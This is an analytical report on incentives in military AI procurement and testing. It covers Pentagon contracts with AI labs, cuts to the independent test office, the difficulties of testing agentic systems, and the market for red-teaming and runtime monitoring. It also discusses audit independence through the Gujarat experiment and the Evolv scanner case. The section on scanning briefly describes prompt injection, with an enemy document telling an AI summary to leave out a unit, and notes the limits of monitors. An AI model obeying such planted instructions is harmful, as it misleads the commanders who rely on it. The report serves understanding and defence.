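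Employees tried again in late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter urging their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the terms reflected principles against mass domestic surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. The letter may have encouraged him to say so, but those were also the obvious points to address that week.

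In a second letter, on 27 April, Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. More than 600 employees signed it, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". They also argued that Google could not monitor its models on classified networks with no outside connection, and would have to trust the Pentagon.

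The Google workers' letter failed in its main aim, which was to persuade the CEO to refuse AI use in the Pentagon's classified work. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* cites a media report that Google had already reached an agreement when the letter appeared. Google was one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements.

Employees had more power in 2018 because Google was deciding whether to renew a single contract, and few of its competitors were as closely identified with the work. By 2026, its main rivals were selling to the Pentagon, and the government had just shown with Anthropic that refusing could hurt a company. Engineers can still threaten to leave, which matters to a company that struggles to replace them. But if the most worried people resign, the company loses those most likely to object to a rushed release.

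Staff pressure mostly concerns what the military may do with a model, and has less effect on how well the model works. The complaint about monitoring is an exception. Google could partly address it while keeping the contract, for example by asking cleared testers inside the Pentagon for regular error counts. A demand for total refusal doesn't allow that kind of compromise.

Specialist military firms probably face much less of this pressure from employees. Someone who objects to weapons is unlikely to apply to Anduril. Its engineers may still argue over whether a drone is ready, but these arguments seldom lead to public letters.

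### Customers and the public

OpenAI's customers could react faster than its employees, and many deleted ChatGPT or cancelled their subscriptions in protest at the agreement. Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and published additional contract wording. The new terms barred intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and required a further contract change before the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could use it.

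The contract language changed after the protest, and the timing suggests the protest helped. The change was narrow, because the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that picks up Americans by accident. The phrase "lawful operational use" in the May agreements does not make clear whether they kept the March wording.

Consumers can exert this pressure because they pay AI laboratories far more than the military does. If a laboratory earned $10bn a year from civilians and $100m from the Pentagon, losing 2% of its civilian revenue would cost it twice as much as losing the military contract. A company that sells only drones and targeting software has no consumer revenue to lose, so public anger has least effect on the vendors whose products are closest to combat.

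The public also reacts to what it can understand quickly. A ban on mass surveillance is easier to explain in a headline than a rise in a detection system's miss rate from 5% to 9% in snow. Laboratories therefore have a reason to publish clear promises about use, but little reason to spend money on tests that their subscribers will never hear about.

### Officials and their careers

The safest choice for a procurement official's career changes over the life of a programme, and at the start it is often to wait. An official who buys from an unknown start-up may take the blame if the product fails, while few officials lose a promotion because equipment never reached soldiers. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, made this complaint in a 2024 report that Schwarz quotes, saying the department's "incentive structures are broken" and prevented innovators from adopting technology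 faster. The board wanted the Pentagon to reward people who took risks.

After the Pentagon has spent heavily on a product, fielding it becomes easier than cancelling it. An official who cancels it has to explain the wasted money, may lose the office's budget for the following year, and can anger members of Congress whose districts would lose jobs. Fielding it gives the official something to show senior leaders immediately, which matters more under Hegseth's monthly progress reviews.

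Suppose a system has a hidden fault with a 10% chance of coming to light each year. An official who moves on after three years has a 27% chance of still being in post when it does. If the system stays in service for 15 years, the chance that the fault comes to light is 79%. Keeping the official in post for four years raises the 27% to 34%, so longer postings help, but the fault is still more likely to come to light under a successor.

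Some officials also hope to work in industry later. Schwarz reports that venture capital firms employ more than 50 former Pentagon officials, who often press the department to spend more on new technology. An official who expects to join such a firm might hesitate to cancel a start-up's programme. But a future employer might equally value someone known for demanding good evidence. People who move between government and industry can also teach engineers what soldiers need.

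The number of officials who move to firms does not show which effect is stronger. A better test would compare how officials treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated similar firms that did not. It would also record which programmes the officials cancelled and what happened to their careers. The claim that officials are rewarded more for fielding systems than for cancelling them rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on complaints from reformers, who believe that officials are rewarded for being too cautious.

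### "Combat-proven"

Officials who worry about blame can find reassurance in a product another army has used in war. Sellers know this, and "combat-proven" has become a common substitute for test results. Israeli arms companies have long used the phrase in export marketing. Israel's defence ministry announced record exports of almost $15 billion for 2024 and attributed the demand partly to the performance of Israeli systems in the war.

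Companies can also market their weapons as combat-tested after use in Ukraine. Schwarz describes Darkstar, an initiative that connects weapons companies with front-line units so that start-ups can "battle test" their products, which raises their valuations. Start-ups can then cite combat use to both investors and foreign buyers.

Use in combat is also real evidence of how well a product works. Ukrainian brigades can buy directly from manufacturers, and units earn points by submitting video of what they have hit, which they exchange for weapons through the Brave1 marketplace. Schwarz reports that destroying a tank earns 40 points and killing a Russian soldier about 12. A unit that wastes its points on a bad drone has a strong reason to choose another supplier next time, so vendors face regular competition that is missing from most Pentagon programmes. Their products also face conditions that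 a test range may not reproduce. Ukrainian personnel found that Anduril's Ghost drone struggled when Russian forces jammed satellite navigation, a problem that a friendly demonstration could easily have missed.

How much a buyer learns from combat depends on who notices each kind of fault.

| Fault | Who is likely to notice | Chance that the vendor hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone crashes or loses its link | The operator, at once | High |
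| Battery fails in the cold | The operator, within days | High |
| Software misses a real target | Perhaps nobody, unless the target attacks or another sensor finds it | Low |
| Software marks a civilian vehicle as military | The people in or near it, if they survive | Very low |
| Software wrongly lists someone for surveillance | Often nobody, including that person | Very low |

Operators complain about the first two because their own lives depend on the equipment. A civilian on the other side of the front has no way to report a fault to a company in California or Tel Aviv, and may never learn that software was involved. The operator may not notice the error either. If a model labels a tractor as a rocket launcher and a strike destroys it, the strike can look successful on video.

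In an invented example, a unit launches 100 drones and 50 of them crash or lose contact. Of the other 50, 40 hit military targets and 10 hit something else, but the unit mistakes five of those ten for military targets. Its records then show a precision of 90% (45 of 50) when the true figure is 80%. The unit has recorded every crash but only half of the wrong hits, so its vendor will probably work on crashes first. The points scheme, as Schwarz describes it, has no deduction for hitting the wrong thing, and without one, units have little reason to recheck the footage.

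Combat results in one setting are also a poor guide to performance in another. A drone that works over open fields in Ukraine may fail at sea or in a dense city. A European police force may learn very little from Israel's experience about false positives in a railway station. A buyer can still use a combat record by asking the vendor how many times users launched the product, where and when, and which version they used. The buyer should also ask who reviewed the strikes. If only the unit that fired reviewed them, the buyer learns a good deal about crashes but very little about mistaken targets.

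## Who tests the systems, and how much testing is done

Front-line units will report a drone that crashes, but someone else usually has to detect when its software misidentifies targets. In the United States, vendors, the armed services and an independent Pentagon office share this testing. The independent office has the least to gain from a good test result, and it lost most of its civilian staff in 2025.

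### Vendors, services and the independent office

The vendor tests first. Its engineers know the product best and can often fix a fault within days, but they also choose the test conditions and which results to show the buyer. The military services test next. Each has developmental testers and a separate organisation for operational testing, such as the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force. These testers don't work for the vendor, but they belong to the service that wants the equipment, and its leaders may have spent years defending the programme's budget.

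The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is separate from the military services. For programmes on its oversight list, the office reviews test plans, monitors the tests and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. It also oversees live-fire tests, which measure how well a weapon destroys its target or a vehicle protects its crew.

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that a military service would not be the only judge of a weapon it wanted to buy. According to a letter from members of the armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create it in response to scandals over poor testing. These included malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

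By law, a major programme must complete initial operational testing before it goes beyond low-rate production, a small first batch, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 10, §4171*, adds that contractor employees who worked on a system may not run its operational tests, and that simulation alone doesn't count as an operational test. The programme pays for its own tests, so a programme office short of money has a reason to want fewer of them.

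### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that the law did not require or that other offices already did. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review requested by the Senate Armed Services Committee, reports that the order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. By January 2026 it was back up to 45. The cyber group had regained nine of its ten posts, while the land warfare group had five of its original 19.

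Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* quotes Hegseth's memo as saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. He estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The claim of redundancy is plausible, because the services already run operational tests, and a central office that reviews their plans adds meetings and sometimes delay. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes.

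That November, Hegseth argued more broadly that the Pentagon should accept more failed purchases so that fewer soldiers go without equipment they need. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

The order also ended a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that stores the office's test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months. It removed nearly all the office's senior executives, who had roughly the rank of a two-star general when they disagreed with a service. The remaining staff told GAO they were covering more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They had particular gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare.

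The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's table shows it is the number left.) Programmes left the list because they had finished testing, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight. Only the last reason is likely to reflect the cuts, since an office with fewer people has a reason to decide that fewer programmes need oversight.

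Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from about 2.5 before the cuts to 5.8 just after them, and was about 3.8 once the office had 45 posts. These figures are rough because they count administrative staff and leave out military staff and contractors.

As Military Times points out, GAO's review identified a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty system reaching troops. It is too early to expect many failures, because a system that got less scrutiny in 2025 may not reach most units for years. Much of the review's evidence comes from DOT&E's own staff, who are well placed to see gaps but also have an interest in a larger office.

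The Pentagon has published even less to support the cuts. According to Senator Warren's office, by May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress neither a justification nor the analysis of the effects that Congress had required. In the letter, Warren also asks who calculated the $300 million and how. By 31 July, DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, so the public lost easy access to the main record of how major weapons perform in tests. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties, but he and his critics will probably disagree about how much is enough.

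### Programmes on the fast route

Oversight is thinnest on the middle tier, the route meant to produce a working capability within five years. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The law that sets out the office's duties does not explicitly mention the middle tier. DOT&E staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, though GAO did not report that any service had done so.

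A service may still thoroughly test a programme that is off the list, but nobody outside the service has to approve the test plan or report the result to Congress. Some of the 95 or so programmes without oversight may be too small or immature to need it. It would help to know how many include software that finds, ranks or attacks targets, since a fault there could kill the wrong people.

Equipment for current operations can move faster still. Defense Acquisition University's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)*, a guide for programme staff, says an urgent programme may use an abbreviated test plan. DOT&E monitors all these programmes and decides which ones to oversee. A short test is often the right choice. For example, a unit under drone attack is better off now with a jammer that works 70% of the time than with none. The buyer can finish the tests after delivery, but it needs staff to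 run them and a reason to act on the results.

### What the test office says about AI

In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Carroll Quade, then acting director, treats AI mainly as something that testers must prepare for. He asks for sustained investment in test facilities, including ways to imitate enemy systems that use AI, and wants vendors to build diagnostic tools into their software so that faults are found early.

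Quade also wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration as the military makes "extensive use of AI", and says that surveys are often the only way to do it. A survey would probably reveal that a vehicle detector overwhelms its analyst with false positives, but little about the vehicles it misses. To count those, testers have to know where every vehicle was, so they usually have to place the vehicles themselves.

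### What AI adds to a test

Testers who fire 30 missiles of one design learn a good deal about the next thousand, because the factory will build those to the same drawings. Inferring later performance from tests is less reliable for AI systems, for several reasons.

A system can score well in testing and still perform badly in conditions that were rare in the test data. For example, if a detector misses 3% of vehicles in the desert and 30% in snow, and 95% of the test images show desert, its overall miss rate is about 4%. In a winter campaign where 80% of the scenes have snow, the same detector misses about 25%. Testers therefore have to report results for each condition separately and collect enough examples of the rare ones, and the buyer should state those conditions in the requirement.

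Models also change. If an update raises the miss rate from 5% to 7%, a tester needs about 2,200 vehicles to test each version with an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. That would be impractical in a field exercise, but a computer can do it overnight with a stored set of labelled images, which is the best argument for automated testing. Someone has to keep adding new terrain, sensors and camouflage to the stored set, though, because it goes out of date.

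Testing the software without its operator can also mislead. The detector might miss 10% of vehicles, and an analyst working alone 15%. Together they would miss only 1.5% if their misses are unrelated and the analyst searches all the footage. But if the analyst comes to trust the detector and looks only where it raises an alert, they would miss at least 10%. The software is the same in both cases, so only a trial with real analysts, long enough for habits to form, can show which figure applies.

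### Agents and the assumptions behind a test

Agents are even harder to test because they carry out a task over many steps, choosing tools and sources as they go. When the Pentagon launched Agent Network, its battle-management project, in June 2026, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether current methods can support such promises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that agents weaken all eight.

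| What testers usually assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into types and sample each type | It combines tools and orders in ways nobody listed |
| They know the inputs in advance | It chooses which sensors and databases to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | It gains new tools or helper agents after certification |
| Repeated trials vary around a stable pattern | A small early difference changes every later step |
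| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while its software does not |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Parts behave the same once combined | Agents act on one another's loosely worded messages |
| An operator can understand it and step in | It moves too fast, or its reasons are too obscure |

The first row is easy to underestimate. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent proposes moving two units, a maintenance team and the force screening the main attack. It would move the screening force an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test plan treats both moves as "reassign a unit" and samples only one, so the agent passes if the sample is the maintenance team.

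Repeated trials make testing more expensive. If an agent took 20 steps, got each right 98% of the time and made its errors independently, it would complete the whole task without error about two-thirds of the time. But an agent's early mistake affects what it does next, so testers cannot work out the failure rate from single steps and have to run the whole task many times.

A hypothetical example from Richard and colleagues shows what can happen when evidence is assumed to stay valid. An agent keeps a naval group's picture of nearby ships up to date from one watch to the next. It stores both its sensor reports and its own conclusions, without marking which is which. Suppose that on Monday it detects a slow contact among fishing boats, concludes that it is a fishing boat too, and stores that label. The officer on the next watch sees "fishing boat" and doesn't know that it is a guess. On Tuesday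 the agent treats the label as fact and asks the patrol aircraft to look elsewhere. By Friday the picture may contain dozens of such guesses.

If testers start every trial with the agent's memory empty, their results describe the agent only as it was before use. Its memory then changes as it works, but its software stays the same, so no rule requires a new test. Freezing the memory would keep the results valid, but it would also stop the agent from passing on what it learns, which was the reason for buying it.

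Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for renewing it. In the naval case, testers could copy the working agent each month, including its memory, and run the original scenarios on both that copy and a fresh one. If the used copy mislabelled 6% of contacts and the fresh one 2%, the accumulated memory would be the likely cause of the extra errors. The vendor could also be required to label each memory entry as an observation or an inference.

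They conclude that testers cannot currently support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for battle management". Where the methods are mature enough, testers can support narrower claims, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission, that software blocks certain actions, or that the agent's results vary by no more than a stated amount between runs. If buyers wrote requirements in this form, vendors would have a reason to build the logs and hard limits that make such claims testable.

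Richard and colleagues argue from how agents are built and did not test any. They note that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They found their dozen interviewees through personal contacts, and they leave the last assumption, about human supervision, for later research. Their analysis is still useful to buyers because it identifies what a vendor has to explain in a test report.

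### A test without a pass mark

Even a good test is of little use if nobody has agreed what result would be acceptable. For example, officials awarded the Army's headset programme, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), to Microsoft without defining the minimum level of user acceptance. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) cites IVAS in its account of how the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programmes have wasted billions, often without producing anything usable.

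Without a pass mark, a vendor and its critics can each read the same test result in their own favour. If 55 of 100 soldiers say they would wear a headset in combat, the vendor can cite the majority and a critic the other 45. The programme office then has to settle the disagreement after it has spent the money. The vendor also doesn't know whether comfort matters more than another feature, so it will probably work on whichever looks better in a demonstration.

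Testing against a pass mark need not be expensive. The Army could have lent prototypes to 30 soldiers for a week of night exercises and required at least 24 of them to prefer the headset to their existing goggles. The headset would have about a 2% chance of passing if 60% of all soldiers preferred it, and about a 97% chance if 90% did. A trial this small would miss rare injuries, but it would distinguish a product that most soldiers want from one that many would not use.

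Nobody knew in 2018 what such a headset could do, so a strict standard might have ended a promising project. Basing the standard on the equipment soldiers already have avoids much of this problem. Officials could also set a low standard for the first prototype and raise it for each later one, provided they did so before each trial.

The Army spent about $1.5 billion on the headset, which is as much as Hegseth expects to save over five years by cutting DOT&E. The test office had its full staff for most of the programme's life, and tests exposed the headset's problems, so the spending is not evidence that a larger office would have saved the money. Officials had not committed in advance to stopping if the results were bad.

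### The alternative testing route

Reformers want the Pentagon to make more use of industry's own tests and facilities, and part of their agenda is now law. Section 218 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 creates an alternative test and evaluation pathway for designated programmes. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025). The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the pathway is for new warfighting capabilities. War on the Rocks notes that it is open to some software and fast-moving programmes but does not guarantee them a place.

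Part of the section refers to "software and covered hardware". *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's version of the unfinished defence bill for fiscal year 2027, would replace those words with a reference to the software acquisition pathway. This might leave hardware out of that part. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central register of test facilities that would include for-profit ones.

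How much the new route changes vendors' incentives will depend on who runs the tests and who sees the failures. The Pentagon can learn more from a vendor's raw results over thousands of runs than from a week on a test range, but much less from a summary written by the vendor's sales team. The existing ban on contractor staff running operational tests suggests a sensible approach, in which the Pentagon uses a vendor's data freely but has someone other than the vendor run the final trial. Commercial evaluators could do some of that work, though they too depend on whoever pays them.

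### Testing early and merging the stages

Quade argues that testers should "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Under the old sequence, soldiers may first use a product years after its design was settled, when faults are expensive to correct. If operational testers join at the start, they can help write testable requirements, which the headset programme needed. They can also put early versions in front of users and reuse the vendor's data instead of repeating its work. Quade expects this to bring equipment into service sooner and expose faults earlier.

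Much of this has support from outside the Pentagon's leadership. In December 2025 GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with good practice in product development, which includes involving testers early, testing repeatedly and getting user feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major programmes and the middle tier, where the Pentagon spends most of its weapons money, largely did not. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the letter from members of Congress. GAO has also criticised the loss of independent testers.

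Critics of merged testing worry that it can hide a system's failures. When a drone crashes during a combined trial, the vendor can call it an engineering run and the Army can leave the crash out of the operational record. The vendor's engineers may be there to fix problems that a unit in the field would have to live with. A tester who has advised on a design for two years may also find it hard to fail the product.

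Repeated testing can also let a substandard model pass by luck. If a model falls short of the standard but has a 10% chance of passing any one test, a vendor that can take ten independent tests and count the best result has a 65% chance of passing. Reusing the same images doesn't solve this, because the vendor can tune the model to them. Either way, the test results improve steadily while the model may be no better in the field.

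Most of these dangers come from losing the records and the final independent check, and a buyer can keep both while testing early. The buyer can log every run before anyone knows the outcome, keep some test data hidden from the vendor, and hold a final trial with soldiers who have not worked on the project. A four-week trial adds about 4% to the schedule of a two-year programme. That delay is worth accepting for a system that recommends targets, although a unit without any defence against drones might reasonably refuse it.

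The same plan does not work for a language model that the Pentagon intends to replace within 30 days of each new release, because the trial could last as long as the model is in use. Most of the testing has to be automated instead, with every version run against the hidden test data. Trials with users could then follow a fixed calendar, with an extra trial whenever the automated error rates change by more than an agreed amount. DOT&E or a service tester would need to own the hidden data and refresh it regularly, which requires steady staff and money even in years when no programme is due for a decision.

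## The market for validation and monitoring

The Pentagon can pay companies to write hidden test data, attack a new model before release, or track its errors once it is in use. The quality of that work depends partly on who pays for it and what else the company sells.

### What companies sell

| Product | What the customer gets | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A set of tasks and a rule for scoring them | An AI laboratory, or a government that wants its own |
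| Red-teaming | A list of attacks or prompts that made the system misbehave | The developer, before release |
| Certification | A statement that a product or company meets a written standard | The vendor |
| Runtime monitoring | Software that checks inputs and outputs during use and raises alerts | The organisation using the system |
| Audit | An outsider's report on a system or on a company's procedures | The company under audit |

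A vendor that pays for red-teaming usually wants to find faults while they are cheap to fix, but it may prefer to keep the findings private. When the same vendor pays for a certificate to show customers, it wants its system to pass. The organisation that uses a system has the best reason to want honest monitoring, although its staff may switch the monitor off if it raises too many false alarms.

A runtime monitor also has no access to the right answers. Suppose a detector used to find vehicles in 12% of drone images and now finds them in only 5%. The monitor can flag the drop, but it can't determine whether the detector is failing in snow or the enemy has moved its vehicles. To find out, someone has to look at a sample of the images every week. Buyers can easily forget to budget for that person when they buy the software.

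### Why scanning is easier to sell than field testing

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read. An enemy could plant a document with hidden instructions to leave a certain unit out of any AI summary. Scanners test a model against thousands of these attacks or filter them out during use.

If a scanner runs 100,000 attacks at one cent each, the customer pays $1,000 and gets a percentage score by the next morning. A field trial in which 20 analysts use a vehicle detector for ten days, at $600 a day each, costs $120,000, excluding the vehicles and the range. If the analysts review 4,000 scenes, each result costs $30, or 3,000 times as much as one attack. The scanner's maker can also sell the same product to a bank and an army, whereas a winter trial of one detector is worth little to the next customer.

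Recent takeovers fit this reasoning. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, F5 bought CalypsoAI and SentinelOne bought Prompt Security. The firms they bought sold tools for attacking models, filtering prompts or both. The buyers were established security or networking companies that could add these tools to products their customers already paid for. But such companies would be likely to buy security tools anyway, so the takeovers are weak evidence that there is no demand for field reliability. Much of the military's field testing also takes place on government ranges rather than at start-ups that could be bought.

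Scanning models for vulnerability to prompt injection is worth paying for, since an agent that reads captured documents will certainly encounter hostile ones. But buyers may mistake a good scan result for evidence that the model performs well at other tasks, when a model that resists 99% of known injections may still miss a third of the vehicles in snow.

Contract terms can also favour what is easy to check. A call for AI software from NAVWAR, the command that buys the Navy's information systems, requires the vendor to patch serious security flaws within 14 days of discovery. The software must also keep working on an ordinary processor if the graphics processor fails. Both terms are useful, and an official can easily check whether the vendor has met them.

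### What the Pentagon has asked for

A request the Pentagon published on 11 March 2026 is better evidence of what it wants. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology companies, issued it with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, has two parts: a set of government benchmarks and a "harness", software that connects to any vendor's model, runs the tests and scores the results. The agencies want to use it across many programmes, including on classified networks with no outside connection.

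Much of the request is for tasks that are easy to automate, such as running attack prompts and evaluating each new model on arrival. But *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) also quotes a requirement to find out whether people working with AI do better than either people or AI alone. Experts would assess workload and usability, and the harness would simulate damaged networks. The benchmarks must also establish what counts as a good score, which the Army's headset programme lacked. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that the benchmarks must resist gaming and take their baselines from open models, which would give officials a reference point that no bidder controls.

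The Pentagon has asked for more than automated scores, but whether it gets more will depend on how it spends the money, because human trials cost far more than the rest of the testing. Suppose it wants to compare 30 models on five missions, which makes 150 combinations. A computer can score them all in a few nights. If 20 analysts must also spend a day on each combination under each of three conditions (people alone, AI alone with experts checking its work, and both together), the trials take 9,000 analyst-days, or about 40 people working for a year. No agency will pay for that, so the Pentagon will have to choose what to test with people. It could reserve human trials for the few uses where an error could kill someone, and accept automated scores for office assistants.

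Companies had 13 days to respond, which is enough time to pitch an existing product but not to design a new way of measuring how analysts and software work together.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) covers systems for targeting, intelligence collection and business management. The agency says it is particularly interested in automation that allows continuous testing, but it also wants proposals to include good practice from operational testing. The agency was only asking for ideas, so vendors do not yet earn anything by meeting those terms.

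DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, notes that few tests account for how AI systems adapt to changing data. It wants a testbed that compares agents' behaviour using only the questions they are asked and the answers they give. Testers could then examine a vendor's model without the vendor's help, although they would learn more about how it behaves than why.

*Istari Wins DOW OTA for Mission Engineering Automation Testbed* (Edwards, 2026) describes a prototype deal worth up to $50 million, including possible later phases, to connect and automate the Pentagon's engineering, testing and planning work. The independent test office, DOT&E, is among the project's supporters. This suggests that an office with fewer staff may look to automation for help, though the project isn't specifically about validating AI.

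The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable AI safety benchmarks. Enforcement matters more to vendors than standardisation, because a low score on an unenforced benchmark has no consequences for them, however well the test works.

### An experiment with auditors' pay

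The best evidence on what happens when the tested party pays the tester comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, with readings from three visits. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The safeguards were strong on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

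Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of the most common kind of plant, a textile plant, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. The other plants kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

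- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. Many of these readings were just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

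Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions themselves about six months after the last audits, and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

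Honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was prepared to act on them. The improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four rules together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They tentatively put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with auditors, and that other industries might respond differently.

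### Using the same method for military AI

A military buyer could easily copy some of this. It could pay evaluators a flat fee from a fund that neither the vendor nor the programme office controls, since both might prefer a lenient evaluator. It could also repeat a fifth of the tests. If an evaluator faked five reports in a year, the repeat tests would have about a 67% chance of covering at least one of them. Repeating an automated test costs little, provided the vendor keeps a copy of the exact model tested.

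Random assignment would be harder in defence. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and one could replace another. Perhaps only a handful of companies have the clearances to test a model on a Top Secret network, and even fewer of them may understand both targeting and machine learning.

A larger difference is that the engineering colleges could take another sample from the same pipe the auditors had measured and compare it with a legal limit. Many military uses of AI have no such limit, and two honest evaluators can choose different test data and reach different results. Paying evaluators independently removes their reason to lie, but it doesn't settle what they should measure. The method is therefore much better suited to checking a vehicle detector against an agreed maximum miss rate than to checking a general claim that an agent is trustworthy.

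### The Evolv weapons scanner

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons. Its customers include schools, stadiums and hospitals. Like small police forces, they seldom employ anyone who can test such a product. According to Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Evolv said its Express scanner could screen up to 3,600 people an hour, nearly ten times as many as a conventional metal detector. The events described here mostly took place between 2021 and 2024.

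In 2021 Evolv let NCS4, a centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, test its scanner. The centre's public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. A private version gave it 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, after it missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs (TheStadiumBusiness, 2022). That is ten misses, and with so few trials the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 61%. Even 24% would matter to a school. A high overall score can easily hide such a weakness. For example, nine scores of 3 and one of 1.3 average 2.83.

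According to WCNC Charlotte, the centre released the private version by mistake in response to a records request from IPVM, a research company that covers security technology. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, based on more than 1,000 pages of documents, says that Evolv paid for the testing and helped to set the criteria, and that neither side disclosed the payment.

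BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes emails and a draft of the report in which Evolv employees made tracked changes. They deleted the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected", the score of 1.3, and a statement that the system could not detect every knife. According to IPVM, Evolv then advertised the report as validation by a "fully independent third party".

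Evolv defended the test by pointing to the evaluators, who included a retired Secret Service agent and two security representatives from live events and professional sport. It said it had not picked them, which answers a charge of choosing friendly evaluators but not the charge of editing what they wrote. Evolv said on its request page that the full report contained sensitive security information, available only to qualified professionals under a non-disclosure agreement. The concern about security is reasonable, because a list of knives that get through would help an attacker. But a public summary could have warned that the scanner missed many large knives without saying which ones.

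In October 2022 an Evolv scanner at a school failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which was then used to stab a student. The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against false advertising, says that officials then increased the scanner's sensitivity and the false-alarm rate was 50%. In 2023 Evolv offered customers a more sensitive setting, but warned that it would still miss some knives, cause more false alarms and perhaps require more staff.

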